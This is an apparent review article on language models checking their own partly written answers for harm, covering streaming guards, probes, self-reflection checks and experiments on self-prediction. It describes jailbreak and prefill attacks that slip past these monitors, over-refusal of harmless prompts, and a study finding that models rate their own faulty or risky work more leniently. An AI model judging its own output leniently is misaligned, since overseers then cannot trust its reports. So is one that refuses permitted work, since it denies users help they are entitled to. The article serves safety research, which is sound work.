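# How Well Language Models Can Judge the Harmfulness of Their Own Partial Outputs

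## What it means to judge an unfinished answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token at a time, a token being a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training sometimes fails and the model starts writing a harmful answer. Because the text arrives gradually, a developer can check it midway and cut it off. The model writing the answer could also do the checking. Researchers have tried asking the model whether its text so far is harmful, and they have tried reading a verdict from its internal state. It is unclear how far either verdict can be trusted, partly because many of the relevant experiments measured something slightly different, such as judgements of finished answers or of text that another model wrote.

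In a *prompted self-check*, the model states its verdict in words, or researchers read the verdict from the probabilities the model gives to words like "yes" and "no". Researchers can also get a verdict from the model's internal state by training a *probe*, a small, usually linear classifier, on the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes to predict the next token. Both methods are forms of *self-judgement*. The usual alternative is a *guard model*, a separate model trained to classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A *streaming guard* classifies an answer while it is still being generated.

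### Detecting, forecasting and stopping

The model reads a request, x, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. After t rounds, the answer so far is y(1:t), the *prefix*. The rounds end when the model produces a stop marker, and the finished answer is Y. A *checkpoint* is any point at which the prefix is judged. H(text) is 1 if a text is harmful and 0 if it is not.

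*Detection* is the question whether the prefix already contains harm. It asks for

H(y(1:t)).

*Forecasting* is the question whether the finished answer will be harmful. It asks for

F(t) = P(H(Y) = 1 | x, y(1:t)),

the probability of a harmful ending given the request and the text so far. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, draw the same line. They describe earlier streaming guards as "boundary detection", a search for the first point at which the answer has become unsafe, and train their own guard, StreamGuard, to estimate the expected harmfulness of the likely continuations. With a yes-or-no judge, that expectation is F(t).

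A harmless prefix can lead to a harmful answer. An answer can also open with a hateful slogan and then rebut it, and a judge who read the whole answer could reasonably pass it. Labelling schemes for streaming guards tend to exclude this second case by definition. For example, the scheme in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models, marks every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe.

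Whether to stop is a separate matter, because it depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that cutting off a harmless answer costs a, and letting a harmful one run costs b. Stopping is the cheaper choice when F(t) × b is larger than (1 − F(t)) × a, which works out to

F(t) > a / (a + b).

If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless interruption, the operator should stop the answer whenever the forecast probability of harm is above 0.1, even though about nine in ten answers just above that threshold would have been fine. This rule leaves out the option of waiting. Ten more tokens usually improve the forecast, but in a live chat the user reads those tokens.

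Practical monitors use simpler rules. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) raise an alarm the first time a safety score drops below a fixed threshold, set on labelled examples to keep false alarms under a limit the operator picks. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) stop an answer once their monitor has flagged k tokens. As they raised k, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer support.

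### One request, two answers

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model refuses and offers to help with the user's own network. Another begins "Sure!" and starts a list of steps. Cutting these answers off at a few points gives the following:

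| Prefix | Already harmful? | Harmful when finished? | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | No | Depends on the model | Rarely worth it |
| "I can't help with" | No | Unlikely | No |
| "Sure! Here is how to" | No | Likely | Depends on the costs |
| The same answer, after a first working step | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, though one step is already out |

A detector correctly gives the second and third rows the same verdict, since neither prefix contains anything that would help someone break into a network. A forecaster should give them very different forecasts. Two operators with the same forecast for the third row could still act differently. The operator of a homework helper for children loses little by stopping the answer at "Sure!". The operator of a service for network engineers, who routinely ask such things for legitimate reasons, might wait for the next sentence, which could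 be advice to ask the neighbour for a guest password.

The outcome marked "unlikely" in the second row can still happen. Li and colleagues describe an answer about poaching that starts with its illegality and the damage it does to local communities, then switches to a step-by-step guide at the word "However".

### Why early forecasts stay uncertain

Even a forecaster that knows F(t) exactly is often unsure near the start, because tokens are sampled at random and the prefix does not determine how the answer ends. The forecast changes as text arrives, but averaged over the possible next tokens, F(t+1) equals F(t). The forecast reaches 0 or 1 only when the remaining text can no longer change the label. If F(t) is 0.4, four in ten such answers end up harmful, so any yes-or-no verdict at that point will be wrong at least 40% of the time.

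The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, gives a sense of how uncertain the rest of an answer can be. The researchers collected 500 requests, each with an answer opening annotated as safe. Their model, Ling-3.0-flash, wrote eight continuations of each opening, and a separate guard model judged about 12% of them unsafe. The unsafe share was 2% for the openings that the lab's probe scored as least risky and 43% for those it scored as most risky. The probe's scores therefore helped predict whether unwritten text would be unsafe, but most continuations from even the riskiest group were harmless. The researchers also identified 16 openings from which three to five of the eight continuations were unsafe. Eight samples give only a rough estimate, but if these rates are accurate, no yes-or-no forecast from those openings could be right much more than five times in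 eight.

This uncertainty comes from sampling. If the software always picks the most probable token, the prefix determines the ending. A forecaster with a copy of the model could then find the ending by running the copy until the answer is complete, using as much computation as writing the answer.

F(t) also depends on which model writes the rest of the answer. Models differ even before the first token. Mishra and colleagues gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models, and of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven. The choice of model still matters once part of the answer is written. Kavumba and colleagues trained versions of StreamGuard on continuations from different models and tested them on the same 813 stored unsafe answers. The version trained on continuations by Llama 3 8B flagged 93.8% of the answers by the end of the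 first unsafe sentence, compared with 85.9% for the version trained on continuations by Qwen2.5 7B. Their false alarm rates on a separate set of harmless answers were 5.2% and 4.4%, a gap no bigger than the variation between training runs.

Experimenters can exploit this by changing which model continues the text. A *prefill* is text placed at the start of a model's answer as if the model had written it. If experimenters prefill the refusing model's answer with "Sure! Here is how to", the model may continue with something harmless. The forecast has then changed, but the correct answer for detection hasn't, because the words are the same.

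Text is *on-policy* when the model that judges it also wrote it, and *off-policy* when it came from another model or a person. A prefill is off-policy text presented as the model's own. Most stored test answers are also off-policy when a researcher replays them through a model to read its activations. The difference does not necessarily matter for detection, though there is evidence that models rate text more leniently when the conversation presents it as theirs. It matters a good deal for forecasting. A model's activations may reflect what that model would write next, but the label on a stored answer records what another model wrote, so a probe that correctly forecasts the first model's continuation can be scored as wrong.

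### Counting errors

Suppose a monitor looks at 1,000 prefixes, one from each of 1,000 answers, and 40 of them are harmful. These counts are invented, but the rate of harm is close to that in Mishra and colleagues' data, where 3.66% of answers were harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 48 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 30 of 78, or 38%. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 48 of 960, or 5%. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.51 here.

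All four numbers are calculated at a single threshold, but two other metrics summarise performance across all thresholds. *AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and its chance level is 0.5. *AUPRC* is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves. Its chance level is the share of items that are harmful, which is 0.04 here.

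AUROC and AUPRC can give very different impressions of the same monitor. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless prefixes, and the same recall and false alarm rate, precision would rise from 38% to 94%. AUROC would stay the same, because it compares one harmful item with one harmless item, regardless of how many there are of each. Mishra and colleagues give more weight to AUPRC for this reason, which also makes sense for anyone who expects harmful answers to be rare in real use.

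Changes in the share of harmful items also make it hard to compare results across experiments. On requests from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing whether models comply with harmful requests, the SingProbe probe for Ling-3.0-flash reached an F1 of 0.90 on stored answers and 0.76 on answers the model wrote freely during the test. This drop cannot be attributed to the change in who wrote the answers, because few of the free answers were unsafe and the reference labels changed from the dataset's own to a majority vote of three other detectors. The technical report gives the small number of unsafe answers as the main reason for its modest scores in that setting.

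When a monitor checks the same answer many times, its errors can be counted per check or per answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026), a paper on streaming guards, counts an answer as unsafe if the guard flags it at any point, and Schirmer and colleagues likewise define the false alarm rate as the share of safe answers flagged at any step. A false alarm rate of 5% per check can therefore become a much higher rate per answer. Schirmer and colleagues also measure *detection delay*, which is how much of an unsafe answer has passed when the monitor flags it, averaged over the unsafe answers it catches.

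### Labels for partial text

Every count above assumes that the labels are correct. This is a tolerable simplification for finished answers, though two annotators who read the same 1,050 prompt–answer pairs for Mishra and colleagues marked 161 and 103 of them as harmful. Labels for prefixes have a more basic problem, because the standard judges were written for finished answers.

The HarmBench judge is a prompt that tells a classifier model what counts as harmful behaviour. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) includes a slightly modified version in its appendix. One rule is "Vague or very short instances do not count." Another is that if the behaviour involves programming, the text must contain actual code, not just comments or instructions. These rules make sense for a finished answer, because a model that says "Sure!" and then rambles should not count as a success for the attacker.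 But they force a "no" for the partial answer "Sure! Here is how to", whatever comes next. Such a judge would call longer prefixes harmful more often, even if the direction of the answer were clear from the first word.

Classifiers trained on whole answers can also make the opposite error, flagging harmless text. Li and colleagues trained a classifier based on Qwen2.5-7B on complete answers written by other models. It flagged about 7% of harmless answers when it judged them whole, but about 37% when it judged each growing prefix. Some of that increase must come from giving the classifier many chances to flag each answer, but Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the mismatch between training on whole texts and judging fragments.

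One way to label a prefix is to give it the label of the full answer, as Mishra and colleagues do when scoring prefixes in their study of 41,944 prompt–answer pairs. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks openers such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe answer. Such labels are plainly wrong for detection, but I think the objection is weaker for forecasting than it sounds. "The" also begins many harmless answers, and across enough answers the share of inherited "harmful" labels approaches F(t) for whichever models wrote the data. StreamGuard's training reduces the noise in individual labels by sampling continuations of each prefix, typically 16 from four models, and averaging a judge's scores.

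The other way is to label the prefix on its own. How much this changes the labels depends on how much of a harmful answer is harmless. In the dataset Li and colleagues built, only 46% of the sentences in harmful answers to harmful prompts were themselves harmful. To label single tokens, they had a language model mark harmful sentences and then counted the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. The SingProbe researchers inspected these token labels by hand and found substantial noise. In their own benchmark, a language model reads the answer up to the end of the first sentence, then up to the end of the second, and so on until it classifies the text as unsafe. People then verified a core set of 210 samples.

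Qwen3Guard's training labels combine both ideas. A token is labeled as the start of unsafe text only if at least 85% of sampled continuations from that point are unsafe or controversial, and a second model, instructed not to guess what follows, also classifies the prefix as unsafe. The second check is there because some models produce harmful continuations of almost any text, so the first check alone would flag harmless tokens. For the test set, the Qwen team used human annotators, who agreed poorly about individual tokens, so the team asked them to mark the first unsafe sentence instead.

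The choice of label can reverse a ranking. If 100 harmful answers all open with a harmless sentence and a monitor flags none of those sentences, it is right 100 times under the prefix's own label but wrong 100 times under the label inherited from the full answer. The SingProbe researchers saw a milder version of this in real data when they compared four probe-training methods on the same model with the same training set. A method called Kelp came first, with an average AUROC of 0.991, when the test was whether the highest score anywhere in an answer separated unsafe answers from safe ones. It came last, at 0.919, when each token was judged against labels for where the harm began, and SingProbe led that test with 0.948.

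## Asking the model whether its text so far is harmful

Early tests of self-judgement used finished answers. In *LLM Self Defense*, Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 7B. They pasted each answer into a new conversation and asked a model whether the text contained harmful content. They left out the original request and did not identify the text as the model's own. The missing attribution could matter because models tend to be more lenient towards text marked as their own.

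When each model judged its own answers, the results depended on whether the question came before or after the text:

| Model | Question | Accuracy | Harmful texts caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Before the text | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | After the text | 99% | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Before the text | 77% | 96% | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | After the text | 94.6% | 98% | 9% |

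Llama 2 flagged nearly all the harmful texts whether the question came before or after the text. When the question came first, it also flagged many harmless texts, including steps for opening a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues suggest that a model primed to look for harm before it reads anything becomes overly cautious. Moving the question to the end eliminated most of the false alarms on Llama 2's own answers but a much smaller share on GPT-3.5's, where Llama 2's false alarm rate fell from 80% to 38%.

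These texts were easy to judge. The researchers hand-picked Llama 2's harmful answers for being explicitly harmful, and a complete answer gives a judge much more evidence than an opening sentence. The samples were also small. With 50 harmful texts, a catch rate of 98% means one miss. An accuracy of 94.6% can't come from exactly 100 texts, so that count must leave out a few.

### Judging a prefix by its continuations

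In *RAIN*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) asked the model whether its text was harmful while it was still writing its answer. RAIN, short for Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, is a search procedure. The model writes several candidates for the next few tokens, then judges the text up to the end of one candidate. The software then rewinds and explores further, committing to a candidate only after several of these rounds.

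The check is a multiple-choice question with two options, "harmless", which scores +1, and "harmful", which scores −1. Because models can favour whichever option is labelled A, the software asks the question twice, swapping the labels the second time, and averages the two scores. A model that always picks A scores +1 once and −1 once, which averages to zero.

RAIN doesn't rely on a single verdict about a prefix. It gives the prefix a value, v, which is the average score of all the explored texts that begin with it. For example, the value of "Robbing is" would be the average of the scores for "Robbing is illegal" and "Robbing is a serious offense". If the model calls a share q of the explored texts harmful, then

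v = (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q.

Ten explored texts with two "harmful" verdicts give a value of 0.6. This resembles a forecast, with q standing in for F(t), the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, but the explored texts are usually still unfinished, and the software doesn't choose them at random. It favours branches that have scored well and probable branches that it has rarely tried. The average therefore gives more weight to safe continuations, and q will tend to be lower than the share of harmful answers the model would write without this search.

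In the RAIN paper, Li and colleagues also measured how often the models' verdicts were correct on a dataset of sensitive questions, taking GPT-4's labels as the truth. None of these models had gone through the usual safety training for chat assistants.

| Family | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 52% | 60% | 81% | 84% | – |
| Llama 2 | 52% | 61% | – | – | 98% |

Accuracy rises steeply with model size, but the results in the middle of the table are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the texts were harmful. GPT-4 rated about 82% of LLaMA 30B's ordinary answers to such questions as harmless. If the test texts had the same mix, labeling every one "harmless" would be as accurate as LLaMA 30B was.

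Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the larger model could distinguish harmless answers from harmful ones. Each model wrote 500 answers to a request and chose the one it judged best. For LLaMA 7B, the share of harmless answers stayed at 64.4%, as expected if its choices were close to random. For LLaMA 30B, it rose from 82.2% to 88.1%. RAIN's guided search raised the share to 69.3% for the 7B model and 97.0% for the 30B model, and for the 30B model it took about four times as long as normal generation. Even weak verdicts can apparently help when a search averages many of them.

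### Progressive Self-Reflection

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, replaced the search with a simple check at regular intervals. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection, needs no change to the model itself:

1. The model writes 32 tokens. (A later comparison of intervals favoured 16.)
2. The software places the text so far inside a reflection. It begins "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful" and breaks off just where the verdict should come.
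3. The software compares the probabilities that the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word.
4. If "harmless" is at least as probable, the software removes the reflection and the model continues its answer. Otherwise the software goes back to the last checkpoint that passed, and the model either tries again from there or gives a safe fallback answer.

The two probabilities can be turned into a single score, the normalised harm probability:

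p(harmful) / (p(harmful) + p(harmless)).

Suppose the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.12 and "harmless" 0.03. The score is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.8, which is above 0.5, so the check fails. The remaining 0.85 of the probability goes to other words, such as "about" or "a", and does not affect the score. Probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0003 would also give 0.8, even though neither word would then be a likely continuation.

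Phan and colleagues don't make clear whether the model can see the user's request during the check. Their template contains only the text so far, but elsewhere they describe the reflection as "injected" or "appended" during generation, which suggests that the request still precedes it. Seeing the request could change the verdict. For example, "Leave it in a warm place for two days" is harmless in an answer about bread dough but may be harmful in one about growing bacteria. But a request written to mislead the model could also mislead it when it judges the text.

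The researchers varied the number of checks. One check covers only the first 32 tokens, eight cover the first 256, and the last setting continues checking to the end of the answer, which could run to 512 tokens in the jailbreak tests. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three kinds of test. The first uses HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that the researchers combined with harmful prefills. The other two disguise the request, one as a coding task and the other as a word game.

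| Checks | HEx-PHI: Llama | HEx-PHI: Qwen | Code: Llama | Code: Qwen | Word games: Llama | Word games: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 44% | 96% | 93% | 89% | 96% |
| 1 | 11% | 7% | 92% | 68% | 85% | 93% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 91% | 61% | 82% | 93% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 81% | 55% | 74% | 93% |
| 8 | 7% | 4% | 71% | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| To the end | 6% | 3% | 61% | 30% | 46% | 85% |

On HEx-PHI, most of the improvement comes from the first check. The attack success rate against Llama falls from 77.5% to 11.1% with one check and to 5.9% when checks continue to the end. The text judged in the first check includes the prefill, so the check partly tests whether the model notices harm in words it didn't write.

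The disguised requests follow a different pattern. For Llama, the first check hardly helps, and the benefit grows slowly with later checks. This could be because the harm only becomes recognisable later in the answer, or because more checks give the model more chances to flag it. Phan and colleagues say the failures occur because the method can only catch what the model itself recognises as harmful. If the model misses the harm in a disguised request, it can also miss it in its own answer.

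The results also vary a lot between other attacks. One that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers succeeded against Llama about half the time without checks and never with one check. Another uses a second model to keep rewording the request until it works. One check lowered its success rate only from 29% to 27%, and checks continuing to the end lowered it to 18%.

Safety training doesn't seem to be necessary for the check to work. With the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no training as an assistant, the share of harmful requests in HEx-PHI that succeeded fell from 89.4% to 14.0% with one check, and to 5.5% with repeated checks until the end of the response. The checks worked less well on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, where about 16% still succeeded regardless of the number of checks.

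Some of the remaining failures may be problems with the benchmarks. Phan and colleagues looked at prompts that kept getting through and found questions about using tax shelters to reduce taxable income and about cannabis edibles. GPT-4o also answered these questions, and a self-check is arguably right to let such answers pass.

Checking every answer to the end is slow, so the researchers also trained a small network to predict how many checks to run for each request. The network's input is the model's internal representation of the request and the first few tokens of the answer. With ten-token prefills, this adaptive method reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama to 8%, compared with 10% for a fixed schedule of one check. On a set of harmless chat summaries, the adaptive method took about 4,000 seconds and the fixed schedule took 4,822.

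### From attack success to the accuracy of a verdict

Phan and colleagues conclude that language models are inherently able to judge whether their own text is harmful. The fall in attack success somewhat supports this, but it only indirectly measures how often the models' judgments are correct.

The figures can be converted into something closer to recall. If a flagged answer always ends harmlessly and an unflagged answer is unaffected by the check, the share of harmful answers that the checks catch is

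1 − (attack success with checks / attack success without checks).

With a single check, this gives 86% for Llama and 85% for Qwen on HEx-PHI, but only 4% and 3% on word games. When checks continue to the end of the output, the word-game figures rise to 48% for Llama and 11% for Qwen. The same model can therefore appear to judge harmfulness very well or very poorly, depending on how the attacker phrased the request.

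The assumptions behind this calculation are questionable. The experiments always used the most probable next token, so returning to an earlier checkpoint would reproduce the same harmful text unless something else changed. For example, the model might receive a prepared refusal to continue from, or the reflection might stay in its context. The researchers observe that asking a model about its text can steer it towards safer answers, so some of the improvement could come from the question itself, whatever the model's verdict.

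Some evidence suggests that a reminder alone has little effect. As a baseline for their own method, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECTOR*, told the same two models to reflect while answering. Across eleven safety tests, Llama's scores changed by between −2 and +9 percentage points, and Qwen's by between −9 and +12. These changes are small next to a drop from 77.5% to 11.1%, although the tests were different and an instruction given at the start is easier to ignore than a sentence inserted halfway through. Progressive Self-Reflection also doesn't leave the decision to the model, since the software asks the question and acts on the answer.

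The attack success rate also doesn't account for false alarms, so a check that flagged every text would bring it down to zero. Phan and colleagues address this by testing ordinary tasks, on which the checks made almost no difference. With checks running to the end, Llama's accuracy on school arithmetic problems was 80.7%, compared with 79.8% without any, and its summaries of chat messages were about as good as before. False alarms must therefore be rare on such tasks. But arithmetic is very unlike harmful text, and a judge that passes this test could still flag a crime novel or a chemistry lesson.

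The same difficulty affects the paper's most direct evidence, a set of density plots of the normalised harm probability. In these plots, text from the harmful-request datasets scores differently from text produced on arithmetic and summarising tasks. But the plots compare datasets, and the individual prefixes have no labels. A judge that only recognised dangerous topics would also separate the datasets. Text from a harmful-request dataset can also be harmless. Without any checks, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of AdvBench requests, so almost everything it wrote in that run must have been refusals or other safe text, and a high harm score on those prefixes would be a mistake.

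### Measuring the probability of a disclaimer

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, which was also tested on harmless requests that look suspicious. The researchers had noticed that models sometimes write a harmful answer and then add a warning that it is illegal. They reasoned that the model might detect the harm earlier, but that its tendency to continue fluently keeps the warning from appearing. Their software pauses at a random fifth of the tokens, adds "Note that this is" to the answer, and measures the probability the model assigns to "illegal and unethical" as the next words, with the request still visible to the model. They call the method SafeProbing, but it is a prompted self-check rather than a probe, because it reads token probabilities instead of activations.

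The score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens in "illegal and unethical":

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + … + log pₙ).

A low L means that the model assigns the disclaimer a high probability. At the main threshold of 2.0, the software stops the answer when the disclaimer's tokens have a geometric mean probability above e⁻², or about 13.5%. The user then gets a fixed refusal.

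One example is an answer that explains how to commit identity theft. After the introduction, L is 4.37, equivalent to a probability of about 1% per token. After the first point, on collecting victims' personal details, L is 0.16, or about 85%. By the closing paragraph, on how people can protect themselves, L has risen to 5.29, because the disclaimer would be odd there even though the harmful instructions are still in the text. The score seems to depend heavily on the most recent text, so it is a poor measure of harm in the whole prefix unless the software keeps the lowest value so far.

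This strongly affects when to ask. Zhao and colleagues used a version of the judge with some extra training to compare checks during writing with a single check at the end, both at the threshold of 2.0. On one jailbreak attack, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave safe answers 27% of the time without a defence, 29% with the final check and 96% with checks throughout. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 15%, 87% and 99%. Repeated checks have an advantage at a fixed threshold because any one of them can stop the answer, but the final check achieved so little for Qwen that this can't be the whole explanation there.

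The results without extra training better indicate what an ordinary model can do. The next table shows the average result across three jailbreak attacks alongside false alarms on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about stealing a car in a video game. A separate guard model decided which answers to the attacks were safe.

| Threshold | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: harmless prompts refused | Mistral: safe answers | Mistral: harmless prompts refused |
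|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 18% | – | 11% | – |
| 1.0 | 75% | 10 | 70% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 15 | 80% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 90% | 23 | 87% | 17 |
| 2.5 | 93% | 38 | 93% | 51 |

The conversion to recall is more reliable here, because a flag always leads to the same refusal and the check leaves other answers unchanged. At the threshold of 2.0, Qwen caught about 88% of its harmful answers and Mistral about 86%. A higher threshold catches a few more but refuses increasingly many harmless prompts. For Mistral, going from 2.0 to 2.5 raised the share of safe answers by less than six points and tripled the number of harmless prompts refused.

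The extra training used about 1,000 examples and led to more safe answers and fewer refusals of harmless prompts. At 2.0, Qwen's share of safe answers rose to 93% and it refused 18 harmless prompts, while Mistral's share rose to 98% and it refused 11. In this version, the original model writes the answer and the retrained copy judges it, so the model is only loosely judging itself.

The wording of the disclaimer matters as much as the threshold. Zhao and colleagues tried four disclaimers on harmful answers from the original Qwen model. The average loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical", 2.28 for "against the law", 2.97 for "unethical and dangerous" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful". With the last of these, about nine in ten answers had a loss above 3.76, so a threshold of 2.0 would have missed nearly all of them. The model and the answers were the same each time, so a loss of 4.39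 may just mean that "not allowed and harmful" is an awkward phrase. Scores from different prompts therefore can't be compared directly.

A threshold that works for one model may also fail for another. The researchers ran the untrained check with a threshold of 2.0 on another set of malicious requests, using an attack that disguises pieces of each request and has the model reassemble them. Mistral gave safe answers in 92% of cases and Qwen2.5 in 88%, but Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B did so in only 48% to 55%. On the other attacks in that experiment, these three models gave safe answers at least 89% of the time. Progressive Self-Reflection was also less effective against disguised requests.

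### Asking a model to predict its own answer

In all of these checks, the model judges text that already exists. To forecast whether an answer that opens with "Sure! Here is how to" will be harmful, a model has to predict what it would write next, because it can't run itself to find out.

The refusal section of *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested how well 15 models could predict whether they would answer a question before they wrote anything. Each model made predictions for about 1,000 questions, some harmless and some about crime or other dangerous subjects. It then received each question in a separate session. In a third session, it read its own response and judged whether it had given an answer. Each prediction was therefore scored against another of the model's judgements about itself.

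Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32% on this yes-or-no test, where guessing would score 50%. A score that far below chance can't come from ignorance alone. Either the model tended to predict the opposite of what it then did, or many of its replies were in the wrong format, which Ezra and colleagues counted as errors. Nearly all the models erred mainly by predicting a refusal and then giving an answer. If the same bias applied to an answer in progress, a model would overestimate its own willingness to stop.

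The benchmark has two other parts. In one, models predicted which words they would list as associations with a given word, and the best score was 63%. In the other, they ranked four exam questions by how hard they would find them. Larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs of questions correctly, and models that reason at length before answering did no better. Of the 15 models, only o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged more than 66.7% across all three parts.

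Newer and larger models did much better in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026). Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, which ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful, and then received the same requests in a fresh conversation. Each request came in three wordings. An automated classifier decided whether each response was a refusal.

| Model | All requests | Requests it usually answers | Requests it usually refuses |
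|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The last two columns cover borderline requests, where a model's behaviour varied with the wording. Accuracy drops sharply on these requests, but I don't think poor self-knowledge explains all of the drop.

Most of these requests drew a refusal in one or two of their three wordings. A model that made the same prediction for all three wordings could therefore be right at most about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did roughly that well. The two Claude models did better, so the Claude models' predictions must have partly tracked which wordings they would refuse.

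Llama's low overall score has a different cause. Gondil separates a model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart from its general tendency to predict refusal. The measure of the first is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where a hit is a correctly predicted refusal, a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Llama's d′ was 3.29, well above GPT-5.2's 2.40, yet its accuracy was nine points lower because it predicted refusal far too often. On requests that it reliably answered, it was right only 68.7% of the time. An operator could correct some of this by demanding stronger evidence before accepting a predicted refusal.

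The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in some cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of its predictions, and 98.3% of those were correct. Llama's most confident predictions were correct only 76.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 gave its highest rating to 80% of its incorrect predictions.

The models made these predictions from the request alone, before generating any text, and they predicted whether they would refuse, not whether their output would be harmful. A response that declines one part of a request and helps with another can still be harmful, but Gondil counted such partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changed, at 79.7%.

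## How models judge their own text more leniently

When a model checks its answer midway, the text it judges is in its own turn of the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that the models they tested often rated the same code or action more favorably when it appeared as their own earlier output than when a user pasted it into a new conversation. They call this difference *self-attribution bias*. The models judged only finished work, so the results are only indirect evidence about unfinished answers.

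### The same work in three positions

Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings in three formats:

1. In a fresh context, a user's message opens a new conversation, presents the work and asks for a rating.
2. In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it within a single answer.
3. In the previous-turn format, the work stands in the model's earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.

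Most ratings used a scale from 0 to 10. The bias for an item is the rating in the model's own turn minus the rating in a fresh context. Leniency is a positive difference for correctness ratings and a negative difference for risk ratings. Both ratings are for identical work, so its style and quality can't explain the difference.

The researchers tested judges on their own (on-policy) work and on off-policy work, which they took from another model or a fixed dataset and prefilled into the judge's turn. They report testing ten models but list eleven, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI and none newer than August 2025.

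| Task | What the model judged | Who produced it | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A patch for a reported bug | The judge or another model | The software project's tests |
| Code risk | A patch that followed a planted unsafe instruction | The judge or another model | Every patch had a vulnerability |
| Computer use | An action in one of 200 scenarios, such as opening a link in a scam email | Fixed in advance | The researchers' own risk estimates |
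| Confidential emails | An action in a simulated office, such as leaking a document | The judge | None |
| Ethical dilemmas | A short story written in response to a personal dilemma | The judge or another model | None |

The code correctness task gives the clearest measure of accuracy, because the tests show which patches work. The bugs came from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues in software projects, and the researchers kept only those that a weaker model had failed to fix. These are the AUROCs for separating working patches from failing ones:

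| Judge | Author of the code | Fresh context | Same turn | Previous turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Given one working and one failing patch, GPT-5 would rank them wrongly about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the same turn. Its ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, and changing the threshold cannot undo that. If every rating had risen by one point, the AUROC would have stayed the same and an operator could have compensated by raising the threshold by a point.

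The table follows the caption of the plot that shows these ratings, but the main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for both the on-policy and the off-policy figures. If the caption is right, the two rows differ in the judge as well as in whether the judge wrote the code, so the gap between them can't be attributed to authorship alone. The comparison within the top row doesn't have this problem.

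There is also some reason to doubt the near-perfect score in a fresh context. In the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a reader pointed out that almost all the judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. That would be strange if the judges' ratings closely tracked correctness.

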